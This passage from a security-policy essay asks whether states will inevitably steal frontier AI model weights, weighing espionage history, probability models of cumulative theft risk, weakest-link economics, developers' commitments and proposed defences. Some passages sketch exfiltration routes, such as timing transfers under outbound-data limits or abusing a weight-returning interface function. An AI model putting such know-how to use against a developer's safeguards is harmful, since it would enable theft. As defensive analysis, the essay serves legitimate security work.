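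GE and the FBI were running this attempt by the end, so we know it failed. Other attempts went better. American prosecutors have accused officers and hackers from the same provincial branch of the ministry of breaking into a series of aerospace companies between 2010 and 2015, partly to get engine designs. Yet China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran, and when the United States suspended exports of those engines for about a month in 2025, China had no replacement ready. A factory that has a drawing of a turbine blade still has to learn how to cast thousands of blades without flaws and how to prove to regulators that they will last.

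**Extreme-ultraviolet lithography** prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, each of which contains around 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers. ASML disclosed in 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If the later date is right, Chinese chipmakers will have gone without the technology for a decade or more after their foreign competitors started using it, despite theft, recruitment and heavy spending. The prototype also suggests that a state can hire people for know-how it cannot get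 by stealing files.

China's attempts to copy engine and lithography technology are the most impressive cases of a determined state failing to get what it wanted, but they are nearly irrelevant to the theft of weights. China obtained files but lacked the skills, tools and suppliers to turn them into products. Stolen weights are already a finished product that any leading state could run.

### Secrets that work as soon as someone copies them

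Brundage offers two better examples of security that succeeds. One is nuclear weapons, which nobody is known to have stolen and used, even though governments have to keep them ready at all times. This shows that a state can combine tight control with constant readiness. But the owner of a warhead is much more likely to notice a theft, because the warhead would be missing from its bunker, while stolen weights are still on the developer's server. The design of a nuclear weapon can also be copied, and spies have stolen such designs, beginning with Fuchs.

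Brundage's other example, the root keys that help secure websites, is a closer comparison. When a browser checks that a bank's website is genuine, it relies on a chain of digital signatures that leads back to a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites. The authority makes its most important signatures with a root key, which is a secret number. Anyone who copied that number could impersonate almost any site, so it would be very useful to a state. Authorities keep root keys in tamper-resistant hardware, usually offline, and several people must be present to use one. No state is publicly known to have copied a major authority's root key.

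Still, root keys are much easier to protect than weights in one respect. An authority may take its root key out only a few times a year, because lesser keys do the everyday work, while a frontier model answers requests all day. Brundage is right that billions of people depend on root keys, but hardly anyone ever uses one directly. It would be fairer to compare weights with keys that are in constant use, and some of those have been lost:

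- In 2011 intruders entered RSA, an American company whose small electronic tokens generated login codes for banks, armies and arms manufacturers. They stole the secret values behind the codes, and an attack on Lockheed Martin followed within months. American officials blamed China. Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired*, published ten years later, describes a server for these values that RSA had meant to keep off the internet and had left connected for convenience.
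- In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by then. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.
- John Walker, an American naval officer, began selling the Soviet Union the settings for the Navy's cipher machines in 1967, and later recruited others to keep the supply going. This lasted until 1985, after Walker's former wife had told the FBI.

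In 2011 another intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and used its equipment to sign more than 500 false certificates. One for Google was then used against people in Iran. The hardware may have prevented the signing keys from being copied, as designed, but the intruder did not need a copy to use them. A spy who controlled a developer's servers might likewise be able to run a model without exporting its weights, but would lose access once the developer noticed.

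Of all the cases, these keys are the best evidence on secrets that still work when copied, and the results are mixed. Keys stayed safe where the owner kept them in special hardware and accepted the inconvenience. RSA had chosen convenience instead. The Microsoft case is harder to classify because nobody knows what went wrong. Limits on outgoing data can also help protect weights but not keys, which are too small for such limits to stop.

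### What the public never hears about

The cases above are a biased sample that makes defence look worse than it is. An agency that stops a theft seldom announces it, because the thief would learn what to avoid next time. Secrets that are still being kept are also missing. Ultra and GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography can be included only because Britain revealed them decades later.

Undetected thefts make defences look stronger than they are. The public did not learn that Oscar Seborer had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos until two historians identified him in 2019, more than 70 years later. Ladish argues that most state attacks are never detected, on the grounds that most names on leaked NSA target lists do not appear in public reports of breaches. But the NSA may have failed to get into some of those targets, and some victims may have noticed and kept quiet. The comparison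 therefore suggests a slightly weaker conclusion, that the public hears about only a small share of what a leading intelligence service does.

A simple model shows how badly these effects can distort a count. Let s be the true share of attempts that succeed, a the chance that a success becomes public, and b the chance that a failure does. The share of successes among the cases we hear about is then

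s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

If the public learns of 40% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones, and half of all attempts succeed, successes will make up 89% of known cases. Even if only a fifth succeed, they will make up 67%. But if thieves usually go unnoticed, so that only 5% of successes become public, while prosecutors publicise 20% of failures, a true success rate of 80% will appear as 50% in the known cases. Nobody knows what share of successes or failures becomes public in state espionage, and these shares must differ a lot between, say, the hack of the US Office of Personnel Management and the recruitment of one engineer.

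The same reasoning applies to the lack of confirmed thefts of frontier weights. If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, five thefts would all stay hidden only 3% of the time, so the lack of confirmed cases would be reassuring. If the chance were 10%, all five would stay hidden 59% of the time. The lower figure seems more realistic for a careful intelligence service. The Llama, Miqu and NovelAI leaks became public because someone posted the files, and a state that wanted the weights for itself would be very unlikely to do that.

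The absence of reported thefts is evidence against some kinds of theft. If a Chinese company had released a lightly altered copy of an American model, researchers would have had a good chance of recognising it, as users quickly suspected where Miqu came from. The absence is much weaker evidence against a copy running inside a weapons laboratory. Frontier weights have also been an obvious target for only about four years, so a theft may not have been discovered yet. OPM took 11 months to find its intruder, and the Navy took 17 years to learn about Walker.

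We can also check some cases of espionage better than others. Germany lost the war and the Allies read its files, so historians can say with confidence that it failed to discover Ultra. We know about Xu because the FBI was on the other end of the correspondence. Nobody outside China can search the Ministry of State Security's archives for weights, or for records of failed attempts to get them. If the ministry has already tried and failed to steal weights, it may be a long time before anyone can prove it.

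### What success rate the cases support

We can't calculate a success rate for espionage from this history, because nobody has a list of all attempts, and a tally of famous cases would mostly reflect which cases became famous. It is also unclear whether to estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, the chance that a secret survives ten years of operations, or the chance that it survives until it no longer matters. Ultra did very well by the last measure, since it stayed secret from Germany throughout the war.

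As a rough rule, the owner of valuable data should expect to lose at least part of it if it is spread over many networked machines at several organisations and a leading state wants it for years. The OPM and F-35 cases support this, as do many others. The same rule applies to a secret known to a large staff if some of them sympathise with the other side. This is good evidence for the weak claim, because today's developers have large staffs, many suppliers and, by Anthropic's own account, no defence that would stop a capable state.

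States have succeeded in some public cases and failed in others when trying to steal secrets that work when copied but are held in a few tightly controlled places. These cases are too few to give even a rough success rate. There are no cases involving a file of several terabytes behind something like SL5, because nobody has built that protection for weights.

The successes give little support to the strong claim, partly because many of them were not very hard. The claim is about top-priority operations, whereas the hackers who breached OPM got in with a contractor's login. When a state succeeds without using its best methods, this shows that the defence was poor, but not what those methods could do against a good one. The atomic spies are the most serious evidence for the strong claim, since the Soviet Union gave the bomb very high priority and the United States guarded it in a remote laboratory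 with censored mail. But Fuchs took an understanding of how to build the bomb, which corresponds to a developer's algorithmic secrets. Stealing the weights themselves would require getting several terabytes of data past the developer's security.

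## How small risks add up over people, copies and years

Premise 3 is that a state can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. People who expect theft find this premise useful because it does not require any single attempt to be likely to work. Even if each attempt has a tiny chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds becomes large after enough attempts.

Suppose that each attempt to steal a developer's weights has probability p of succeeding, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts have no influence on one another, two of them both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The state gets the weights unless every attempt fails, so the chance of at least one success is

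1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 10%, two attempts give a 19% chance of theft. Adding the two risks would give 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the 1% chance that both attempts succeed. For small risks, adding is nearly right, and n × p is a good guide to the total. When n × p reaches about 0.7, the chance of theft is roughly half, and at 3 it is about 95%. If p stays fixed at anything above zero, the chance of theft approaches 100% as n grows. This is the mathematical basis for the claim that theft is inevitable.

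Besides attempted cyberattacks, the number n in this formula can count the people who might betray the company, the places that hold a copy of the weights, or the years that pass.

### People with access

Suppose 2,000 people can take the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing them for a foreign state. Over three years that makes 6,000 person-years of risk, and the chance of at least one theft is 99.8%. If only 30 people can take the weights, the chance falls to 8.6%.

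| People able to take the weights | Chance of at least one theft in three years |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 30 | 8.6% |
| 20 | 5.8% |

The staff are equally trustworthy in every row; only their number changes, and the developer largely chooses it. The upper rows are not absurd, since Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees could interact with the weights at the end of 2024. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Thousands of others could still use the model without being able to copy it.

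Requiring two people to approve each copy helps a small group far more than a large one. If each of 20 people has a 0.1% chance of being willing to help a spy in a given year, the chance that at least one is willing is 2%, but the chance that at least two are is only 0.02%. With 2,000 people, about two would be willing on average, so the same rule lowers the yearly chance only from 86% to 59%.

A developer does not fully control who has access to its weights. Anthropic's current protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) means its own employees, not people at Amazon or Google who have lasting access to systems that process the weights. If that reading is right, a developer that counts only its own staff could place itself in the table's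 30-person row when far more people have access.

A state can also raise p by choosing whom to approach or whom to send. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes operatives who get remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. It warns that one compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. Theft that fast is realistic for documents and code, but not for weights behind a working limit on outgoing data.

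### Copies and years

The risk also adds up across copies. If 40 data centres each hold the weights and each has a 1% yearly chance of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft in three years is 70%. With five data centres it is 14%. A developer that serves customers all over the world may need many sites, so it has less freedom to reduce the number of sites than the number of staff who can copy the weights.

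The risk of theft also adds up over time, and nobody can cut the number of years. Greenblatt's "state-proof" standard allows a 10 to 20% chance of theft over two years. If that rate persists for ten years, which is five such periods, the chance of no theft is between 0.8^5 (33%) and 0.9^5 (59%), so the chance of at least one theft is 41 to 67%.

This is probably the strongest form of premise 3, because it applies even to a developer with far better protection than any has today. Security that will probably hold for two years may well fail within ten. To keep the ten-year risk to 5%, a developer would need about a 99% chance of preventing theft in each two-year period. However, a 41% chance of theft is far from inevitable, and all of these figures assume that the periods are independent and the rate is constant.

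### Attempts that succeed or fail together

The formula holds only if each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, but a single control can stop many attempts at once. Suppose the developer with 2,000 potential thieves installs a hardware limit on outgoing data, and there is a 90% chance that the limit works against all of them for the whole three years. Each person's yearly risk falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the formula then gives a 45% chance of theft. The real chance is about 10%, which is the chance that the limit fails, because somebody would then almost certainly get the file out.

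The effect is reversed for barriers that a thief has to get through one after another. If four barriers each have a 10% chance of failing and are independent, all four will fail only 0.01% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance that one flaw opens all four, the total rises to about 1%, a hundred times higher. RAND therefore asks for "independent security layers" at its higher levels, each of which should stay secure even if an attacker has completely defeated the others. It wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

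It is hard to make defences independent because they often share suppliers. In the SolarWinds hack, attackers hid malicious code in one company's software updates. According to RAND, the attack affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and many American government departments, including the Pentagon and the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. A developer's four layers of defence might all rely on the same piece of software.

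Correlation therefore makes theft less likely if it causes many thieves to fail together, but more likely if it causes many barriers to fail together. The 99.8% figure does not account for the first effect, and someone calculating confidently from eight layers at SL5 could easily overlook the second.

### A rate that changes

The chance of theft approaches certainty only if the yearly risk does not fall too quickly. If a developer faces a 20% risk in the first year and halves it every year after that, the chance that a theft ever happens is about 35%, even if the state keeps trying forever, because the later risks shrink too fast to add up to much. If the risk instead starts at 2% and doubles every year, the chance of theft passes 50% within five years.

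The yearly risk of theft could fall if developers finish stronger data centres and use AI to find their own security flaws, or rise if states use AI to attack and put more effort into theft as models become more valuable. Assuming a fixed rate makes the calculation easier, but there is no good reason to expect one over ten years of rapid change in AI.

### A rate that nobody knows

Uncertainty about the yearly rate lowers the total risk of theft. A flat risk of 10% a year gives a 65% chance of theft over ten years. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the average is still 10%, but the ten-year chance is only 45%. At 0% the weights are safe, and at 20% a theft is likely within the first several years, so the later years add less. Any other spread of possible rates with the same average also gives a total below 65%, as long as the true rate stays constant.

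In this example the chance of theft cannot exceed 50%, however many years pass. RAND's experts were similarly split over whether any defence could stop a top-priority state operation. Someone who gives each side an even chance of being right cannot call theft inevitable just because many years will pass. They would first have to show that the experts who think a defence could work are wrong.

Each year without a theft should also lower the estimated risk. After five such years, the chance that the true rate is 0% rises from 50% to 75%, and the expected risk for the sixth year falls from 10% to 5%. But the developer can draw this conclusion only if it would have noticed a theft.

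### The months when a model leads

The total risk over ten years may be the wrong figure to use when a state wants one particular model. If the yearly risk is 10% and a model leads the field for four months, the chance of theft in that time is about 3.5%. A state might try much harder to get a model that could automate AI research, but even a yearly risk of 50% would give only about a 21% chance over four months.

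This helps less against the weak claim, which is true if any frontier model is stolen. A developer that releases a new leading model every four months will release thirty in ten years. If each has a 3.5% chance of being stolen while it leads, the chance of losing at least one this way is again 65%.

People who expect theft can also reply that an intruder's access may outlast a model. RAND says that most advanced persistent threats (skilled, patient attackers such as states) remain in a victim's systems for years before anyone discovers them. A spy who breaks in while one model leads can wait for the next and be ready to steal it the day its training ends. The chances of theft for successive models are then not independent, because the same foothold gives access to all of them.

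The reply is strong for a developer with no limit on outgoing data. If a limit is in place and works, a spy who still has access must start a new transfer for each new model. Under RAND's SL4 limit, a copy compressed sixteenfold takes about fifteen months to send out, so a model that leads for four months would be out of date before the transfer finished. A spy who gets around the limit, for example by carrying out a drive, avoids this delay.

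### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

The nearest published attempt to put numbers on this kind of argument is about conspiracies. David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a large group could hide something like a faked moon landing. The model gives each of N people a probability p per year of exposing the secret, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

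φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the NSA's surveillance of internet users, which Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least half by the time each secret came out.

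| Secret | People | Years | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.000409% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

At the lowest of these rates, a group that wants to keep the risk of exposure below 5% can have about 2,500 members if the secret has to last five years, but only 125 if it has to last a century. Grimes assumed that a moon-landing hoax would have involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, and found that it would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

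Grimes's model differs slightly from the simple formula because it uses φ, a probability, as the average number of leaks per year. Since φ cannot exceed 1, a secret needs about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, even if millions of people know it. For the 2,000 insiders above, the model gives a 92.5% chance of exposure over three years, while the simple formula gives 99.8%. For 30 insiders, the two results are almost the same.

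Critics found a more serious error within days. In the online comment *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had used an equation for a constant rate in cases where the number of conspirators changed over time. As a result, some of the graphs showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes published a correction that March and said the conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of people. That seems right, but it doesn't make the estimates of p any better. Martin Robbins objected in the same discussion that three values, one of them more than 50 times the others, cannot produce a general figure. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

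The philosopher Kurtis Hagen gives the fullest critique in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which probably makes p too high for secrets in general. Grimes also counted entire institutions, including all of the NSA's staff for PRISM, when far fewer people knew the secret. That makes p too low. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks the second outweighs the first, but nobody can check this without knowing how many secrets have survived.

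Hagen adds that a leak does not always expose a secret. In 2006, years before Snowden supplied the documents, AT&T technician Mark Klein described the company's cooperation with NSA surveillance, and little happened. Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee study was unethical from its start in 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years, not the 25 that Grimes counted from 1947. With that change, Grimes's method gives a p of about 0.00026%, lower than any of the original estimates.

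For an AI developer, the range of Grimes's estimates matters more than any single value. If 2,000 people can take the weights for three years, the simple formula gives a chance of theft from 2.4% at Grimes's lowest published rate to 77% at the highest. The 0.1% rate in the insider example is about four times Grimes's highest estimate and nearly 250 times the lowest.

None of these rates really belongs in a calculation about weights. Snowden and the other whistleblowers wanted to tell the public about something they thought wrong, whereas a spy's recruit helps a foreign government in secret and has to get a huge file past the company's defences. The model fits algorithmic secrets somewhat better, because one person can give those away in a conversation. Even there, its constant rate is a poor match for a patient spy. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of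 COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls the process "memoryless", meaning next year's risk does not depend on what happened before, but a spy who already has a foothold has a better chance than one starting from nothing.

### Where an estimate of p could come from

No frontier developer has confirmed a theft of its weights, so the record of thefts gives little basis for estimating the yearly risk. Suppose five developers had each been a target for four years, 20 developer-years in total, and none had lost its weights. By the usual 95% standard, that would rule out only yearly rates above about 14%. A 14% rate would give each developer a 78% chance of theft over ten years, so even a perfect record is compatible with theft being very likely or very unlikely. The real record is even less informative, because thefts can stay hidden. Governments may know about some of them, but the *International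 AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence about threats.

Records of insiders who were caught have a similar gap. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This helps in designing an insider-threat programme, but to estimate p, researchers would also need to know how many employees had similar access and how many thieves were never caught. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside American intelligence for well over a decade, and for most of that time any count of known spies would have left her out.

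Forecasts can combine the available evidence, but they can't make up for missing evidence. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether the weights of any AI system developed by a frontier laboratory would be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. One version of the question had only six forecasters. The question also covers much more than state theft, since an employee's careless upload of a minor model would presumably count.

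Deliberate tests are the most promising source of evidence about these risks. At SL4, RAND wants developers to run software inside the protected system that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the outside world, and to have a team start from the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get data out. Such tests can measure some steps of a theft directly, but a few tests show little. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 failures in a row against an unchanged system. The result would also apply only to attackers like the testers, few of whom have a state's unpublished tools or its power to threaten an engineer's family.

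## Theft from the least protected developer

A state that wants a near-frontier model can target whichever developer is easiest to steal from. People who expect theft therefore argue that one developer's excellent security achieves little if a rival with a similar model has poor security.

Suppose five developers have equally good models. One has a 50% chance per year of losing its weights to a state, and each of the other four has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five keep their weights for a year is 0.5 × 0.95^4, or 41%, so the chance of at least one theft is 59%.

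| Change | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| The four careful developers go from 5% to 1% | 52% |
| The weak developer goes from 50% to 10% | 27% |
| Both | 14% |

Each change cuts a developer's own risk by four fifths, but the weak developer's change reduces the overall risk of theft far more than the other four companies' changes combined. Once the weak developer has improved, the other four can halve the remaining risk by improving too.

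These figures assume that a state would not react. Spies who found the weak developer harder to steal from would presumably put more effort into the others. If that raised the four 5% risks to 8%, the total after the weak developer's improvement would be 36% instead of 27%, still well below 59%.

### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this kind of problem in 1983. A public good benefits a whole group, whoever pays for it, and economists had usually assumed that its amount was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer described two other cases: weakest-link goods, where the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, and best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts.

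Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer security and illustrates it with city walls. Suppose two builders contribute efforts x₁ and x₂. If the city has one wall and attackers will climb it at its lowest point, the city's safety depends on min(x₁, x₂). If it has several walls and only the highest matters, its safety depends on max(x₁, x₂).

Keeping near-frontier weights away from a state is mostly a weakest-link problem for developers, while stealing them is a best-shot problem for the state, which needs only one operation to succeed. Security research is also closer to a best-shot problem, because one company could invent a safer way to run a model and share it with everyone, though each company would still have to install it.

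Weakest-link problems can discourage free-riding. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's laboratory experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, people left the work to others least often when the smallest contribution set the result, and most often when only the largest counted. A developer can't rely on another's strong security if attackers will target whoever is least protected. Varian also shows that if all members have the same costs and benefits, they can settle on the level of effort that is best for the group.

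AI developers differ in their costs and benefits. In Varian's model, when members differ in this way, the one who gains least per unit of cost sets the level of security for everyone, and the others have no reason to exceed it. Adding members also weakens security, because the least secure of ten companies is usually less secure than the least secure of five.

The wall analogy is imperfect because a breach harms everyone in the city, whereas each developer guards its own model and loses more than its rivals do if a spy takes it. The leader therefore has a reason to do better than the minimum. If the leader is one of the four careful developers in the example, the chance that a state gets the leader's weights is 5% rather than 59%.

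### Hosts, customers and testers

The least protected copy of a developer's weights may be on another company's systems. If the developer's own systems carry a 5% yearly risk of theft and three cloud hosts each hold a copy with a 10% yearly risk, the yearly chance of losing the weights is 31%. Mistral lost Miqu through a customer, and the intruders at Fireworks AI reached its customers' unfinished models.

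Not everyone who works with a model holds its weights. Outside testers usually send requests to the model as customers do, perhaps with some safeguards switched off. A spy inside a testing organisation might be able to use the model and read unpublished findings about its flaws, but would not have the weights. Most government customers don't hold the weights either. An exception is Los Alamos National Laboratory, where OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer. The lab's classified networks may be safer than OpenAI's own, but an extra copy adds some risk even when its holder is more careful than the developer.

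Foreign data centres are more worrying because the host country controls the police, the power supply and the law. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a very large site in Abu Dhabi. A developer could reduce the risk at such a site by running only older or smaller models there, though it would then serve local customers less well.

### Which developers are worth robbing

A developer is worth stealing from only if its model is better than what the thief can download for free, which rules out more companies than one might expect. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third, and its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the score of a stronger Meta model, Muse Wonder.

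| Developer | Model | Score, October to November 2026 | Free to download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | No |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | No |

On this measure, a spy would do slightly better to download Moonshot's model than to steal Meta's, which scored 44. This became true only on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current index on 27 October, the best downloadable models scored 32. Meta's model might still be worth stealing for some special purpose, since a version of Muse Wonder led one of the nine tests.

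That leaves Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The argument applies fully to these three, because a thief would lose very little by taking the third-best model instead of the second-best. But it depends on one of them being much less secure than the others, and there is no good evidence that one is. The reviews reported in December gave OpenAI and Anthropic the same rating, and the press reports included no rating for Google. If each had a 20% yearly risk, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%, even though none was less secure than the others. If one company cut its risk to 2%, that chance would fall only to 37%.

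The list of companies worth stealing from can also change within weeks. Google's best score rose from 50 to 60 between 27 October and 17 November. According to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), Elon Musk's AI company had gained 23 points since Grok 4.3 and was two points behind the leader in August, on an older version of the index. An investor quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) did not think Musk or Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and by late October only OpenAI and Anthropic had models above 50. A developer can apparently reach the frontier much faster than it can build a secure data centre, so the least protected frontier developer may well be the newest.

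### How many months a theft would save

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models as the time since a closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leader, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar average gap of four months for January to May 2026.

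The lag may be longer than three or four months in the abilities a state cares about most. In October Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, although that was before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Public tests may also understate the lag, because developers of open models can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimated the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private tests, the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, though the new tests were also harder.

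Free models are already useful to spies. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A state that steals a model from a developer near the frontier gets a better one, but it is probably no more than a year ahead of the free models.

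People who make the weakest-developer argument tend to miss that a theft is less valuable when more developers have similar models. If all the leading models are within a few months of each other, a state has several places to steal one, but a theft saves it only those few months. If one developer pulls far ahead, its weights become much more valuable and no other developer's weights can replace them, so the state has to defeat the security of that developer or of somebody who holds a copy for it. A theft from a company a year behind would not even count towards the weak claim.

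All these measurements cover released models, but the most valuable weights may belong to unreleased ones. Axios mentions systems that their developers considered too sensitive to release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true gap between first and third place could therefore be much larger than the gap between their released models.

Nobody outside China knows what unreleased models its developers have either. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thought it quite possible that China had very good models it had not shown anyone. If Stamos is right, China has less to gain from a theft than the public scores suggest.

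### What developers have promised

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

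Those scores are for companies' whole written frameworks, of which protecting weights is only one part, and they don't measure what the companies do. The promises about protecting weights differ mostly in which attackers they cover.

| Developer | Commitment on weights | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection from criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not from states or sophisticated insiders | August 2026 |
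| Google DeepMind | Recommends RAND's SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities, rising to SL4 for one that could automate AI research | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Security controls before it releases a model whose abilities it rates "High" | April 2025 |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | Protection from a motivated attacker that is not a state | August 2025 |
| Meta | For its most dangerous class of model, protection as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | February 2025 |
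| Moonshot AI | Nothing lasting, because it publishes its weights | November 2026 |

None of these is a promise to stop a top-priority state operation. Google's is the most ambitious, since SL4 should stop most state-sponsored groups, but it is a recommendation for a type of model that may not have existed when Google wrote it. The dates matter because companies revise these documents. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear reason.

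Google also wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors in this way could let standards fall across the industry. Varian's model predicts such conditional commitments, and they are not unreasonable for a single company, because SL4 is expensive and benefits the public much less if an equally good model is about to be stolen from a rival.

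### Common standards and their reach

The obvious reply is to make every developer meet the same security standard. Varian's analysis supports this over making companies pay for the harm whenever a theft happens. A company that expects full compensation for any failure has little reason to be careful, and in a weakest-link system one careless company is enough to make theft possible. Varian therefore favours a standard of due care, under which a company pays only if it fell short of the standard. If the standard is set at the right level, each company's best choice is to meet it, provided the others do too.

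Existing rules fall short of this. According to Bengio and colleagues, most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it. California's SB-53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Each company therefore writes its own standard, and can lower its risk of a fine by promising little. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which could exempt a newcomer with a very good model and a small security team.

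The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell in Europe, wherever they are based. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must have a framework and are expected to name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code is closer to a common minimum, but it does not clearly require protection from states, and Meta declined to sign it.

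One American law could currently cover every company whose weights are worth stealing, because the three developers with models well ahead of any free one are all American. The law could also cover their foreign data centres by making developers responsible for their weights wherever they send them. For now, this weakens critics' objection that common standards would fail because American and European rules cannot bind a developer in, say, China. China's leading open-weight developers give their models away, and the Chinese government has little need to steal from a company it can give orders to.

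The objection would become serious if a foreign company matched the American leaders and kept its weights secret. Moonshot could meet the second condition by not publishing the weights of its next model. Russia or North Korea might then find it easier to steal from a company in Beijing than from one in San Francisco, and no U.S. federal or California law would make Moonshot protect its weights.

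## Whether strong enough defences can be built and adopted in time

A common security standard helps only if developers can meet it. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to do so. Premise 4 is a forecast, based on this judgement, that adequate defences will come too late. But RAND was describing the products and data centres of 2024, so its judgement could go out of date.

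In the plan for a national security sprint published by IFP, a Washington think tank, Nevo wrote that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. But chipmakers now sell processors with some of the protection RAND wanted, and engineers have started to write down what an SL5 facility would need.

### Running a model without letting anyone read it

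The simplest proposal is the isolated storage that RAND requires at SL5. Several people would have to review and approve anything that left the isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes could leave each month. A 2-terabyte model compressed sixteenfold takes up 125 gigabytes, so a thief who could use the whole allowance would need only two and a half months to remove it. The protection therefore depends on reviewers who can recognise a disguised piece of a model.

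A narrow interface lets staff use a model without reading its weights. RAND's version for everyday use accepts text and returns only the model's output. Researchers who fine-tune the model get two more functions, one that runs their inputs through it and one that passes corrections back through its layers. The security team has to check each function for ways to abuse it, which can be easy to miss. For example, a script could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns one chosen weight.

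An intruder who controls the server can go round an interface that is only software. Confidential computing is meant to stop this. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and whoever controls the machine could copy them at that moment. A chip with confidential computing decrypts them in a sealed area that the rest of the server cannot read:

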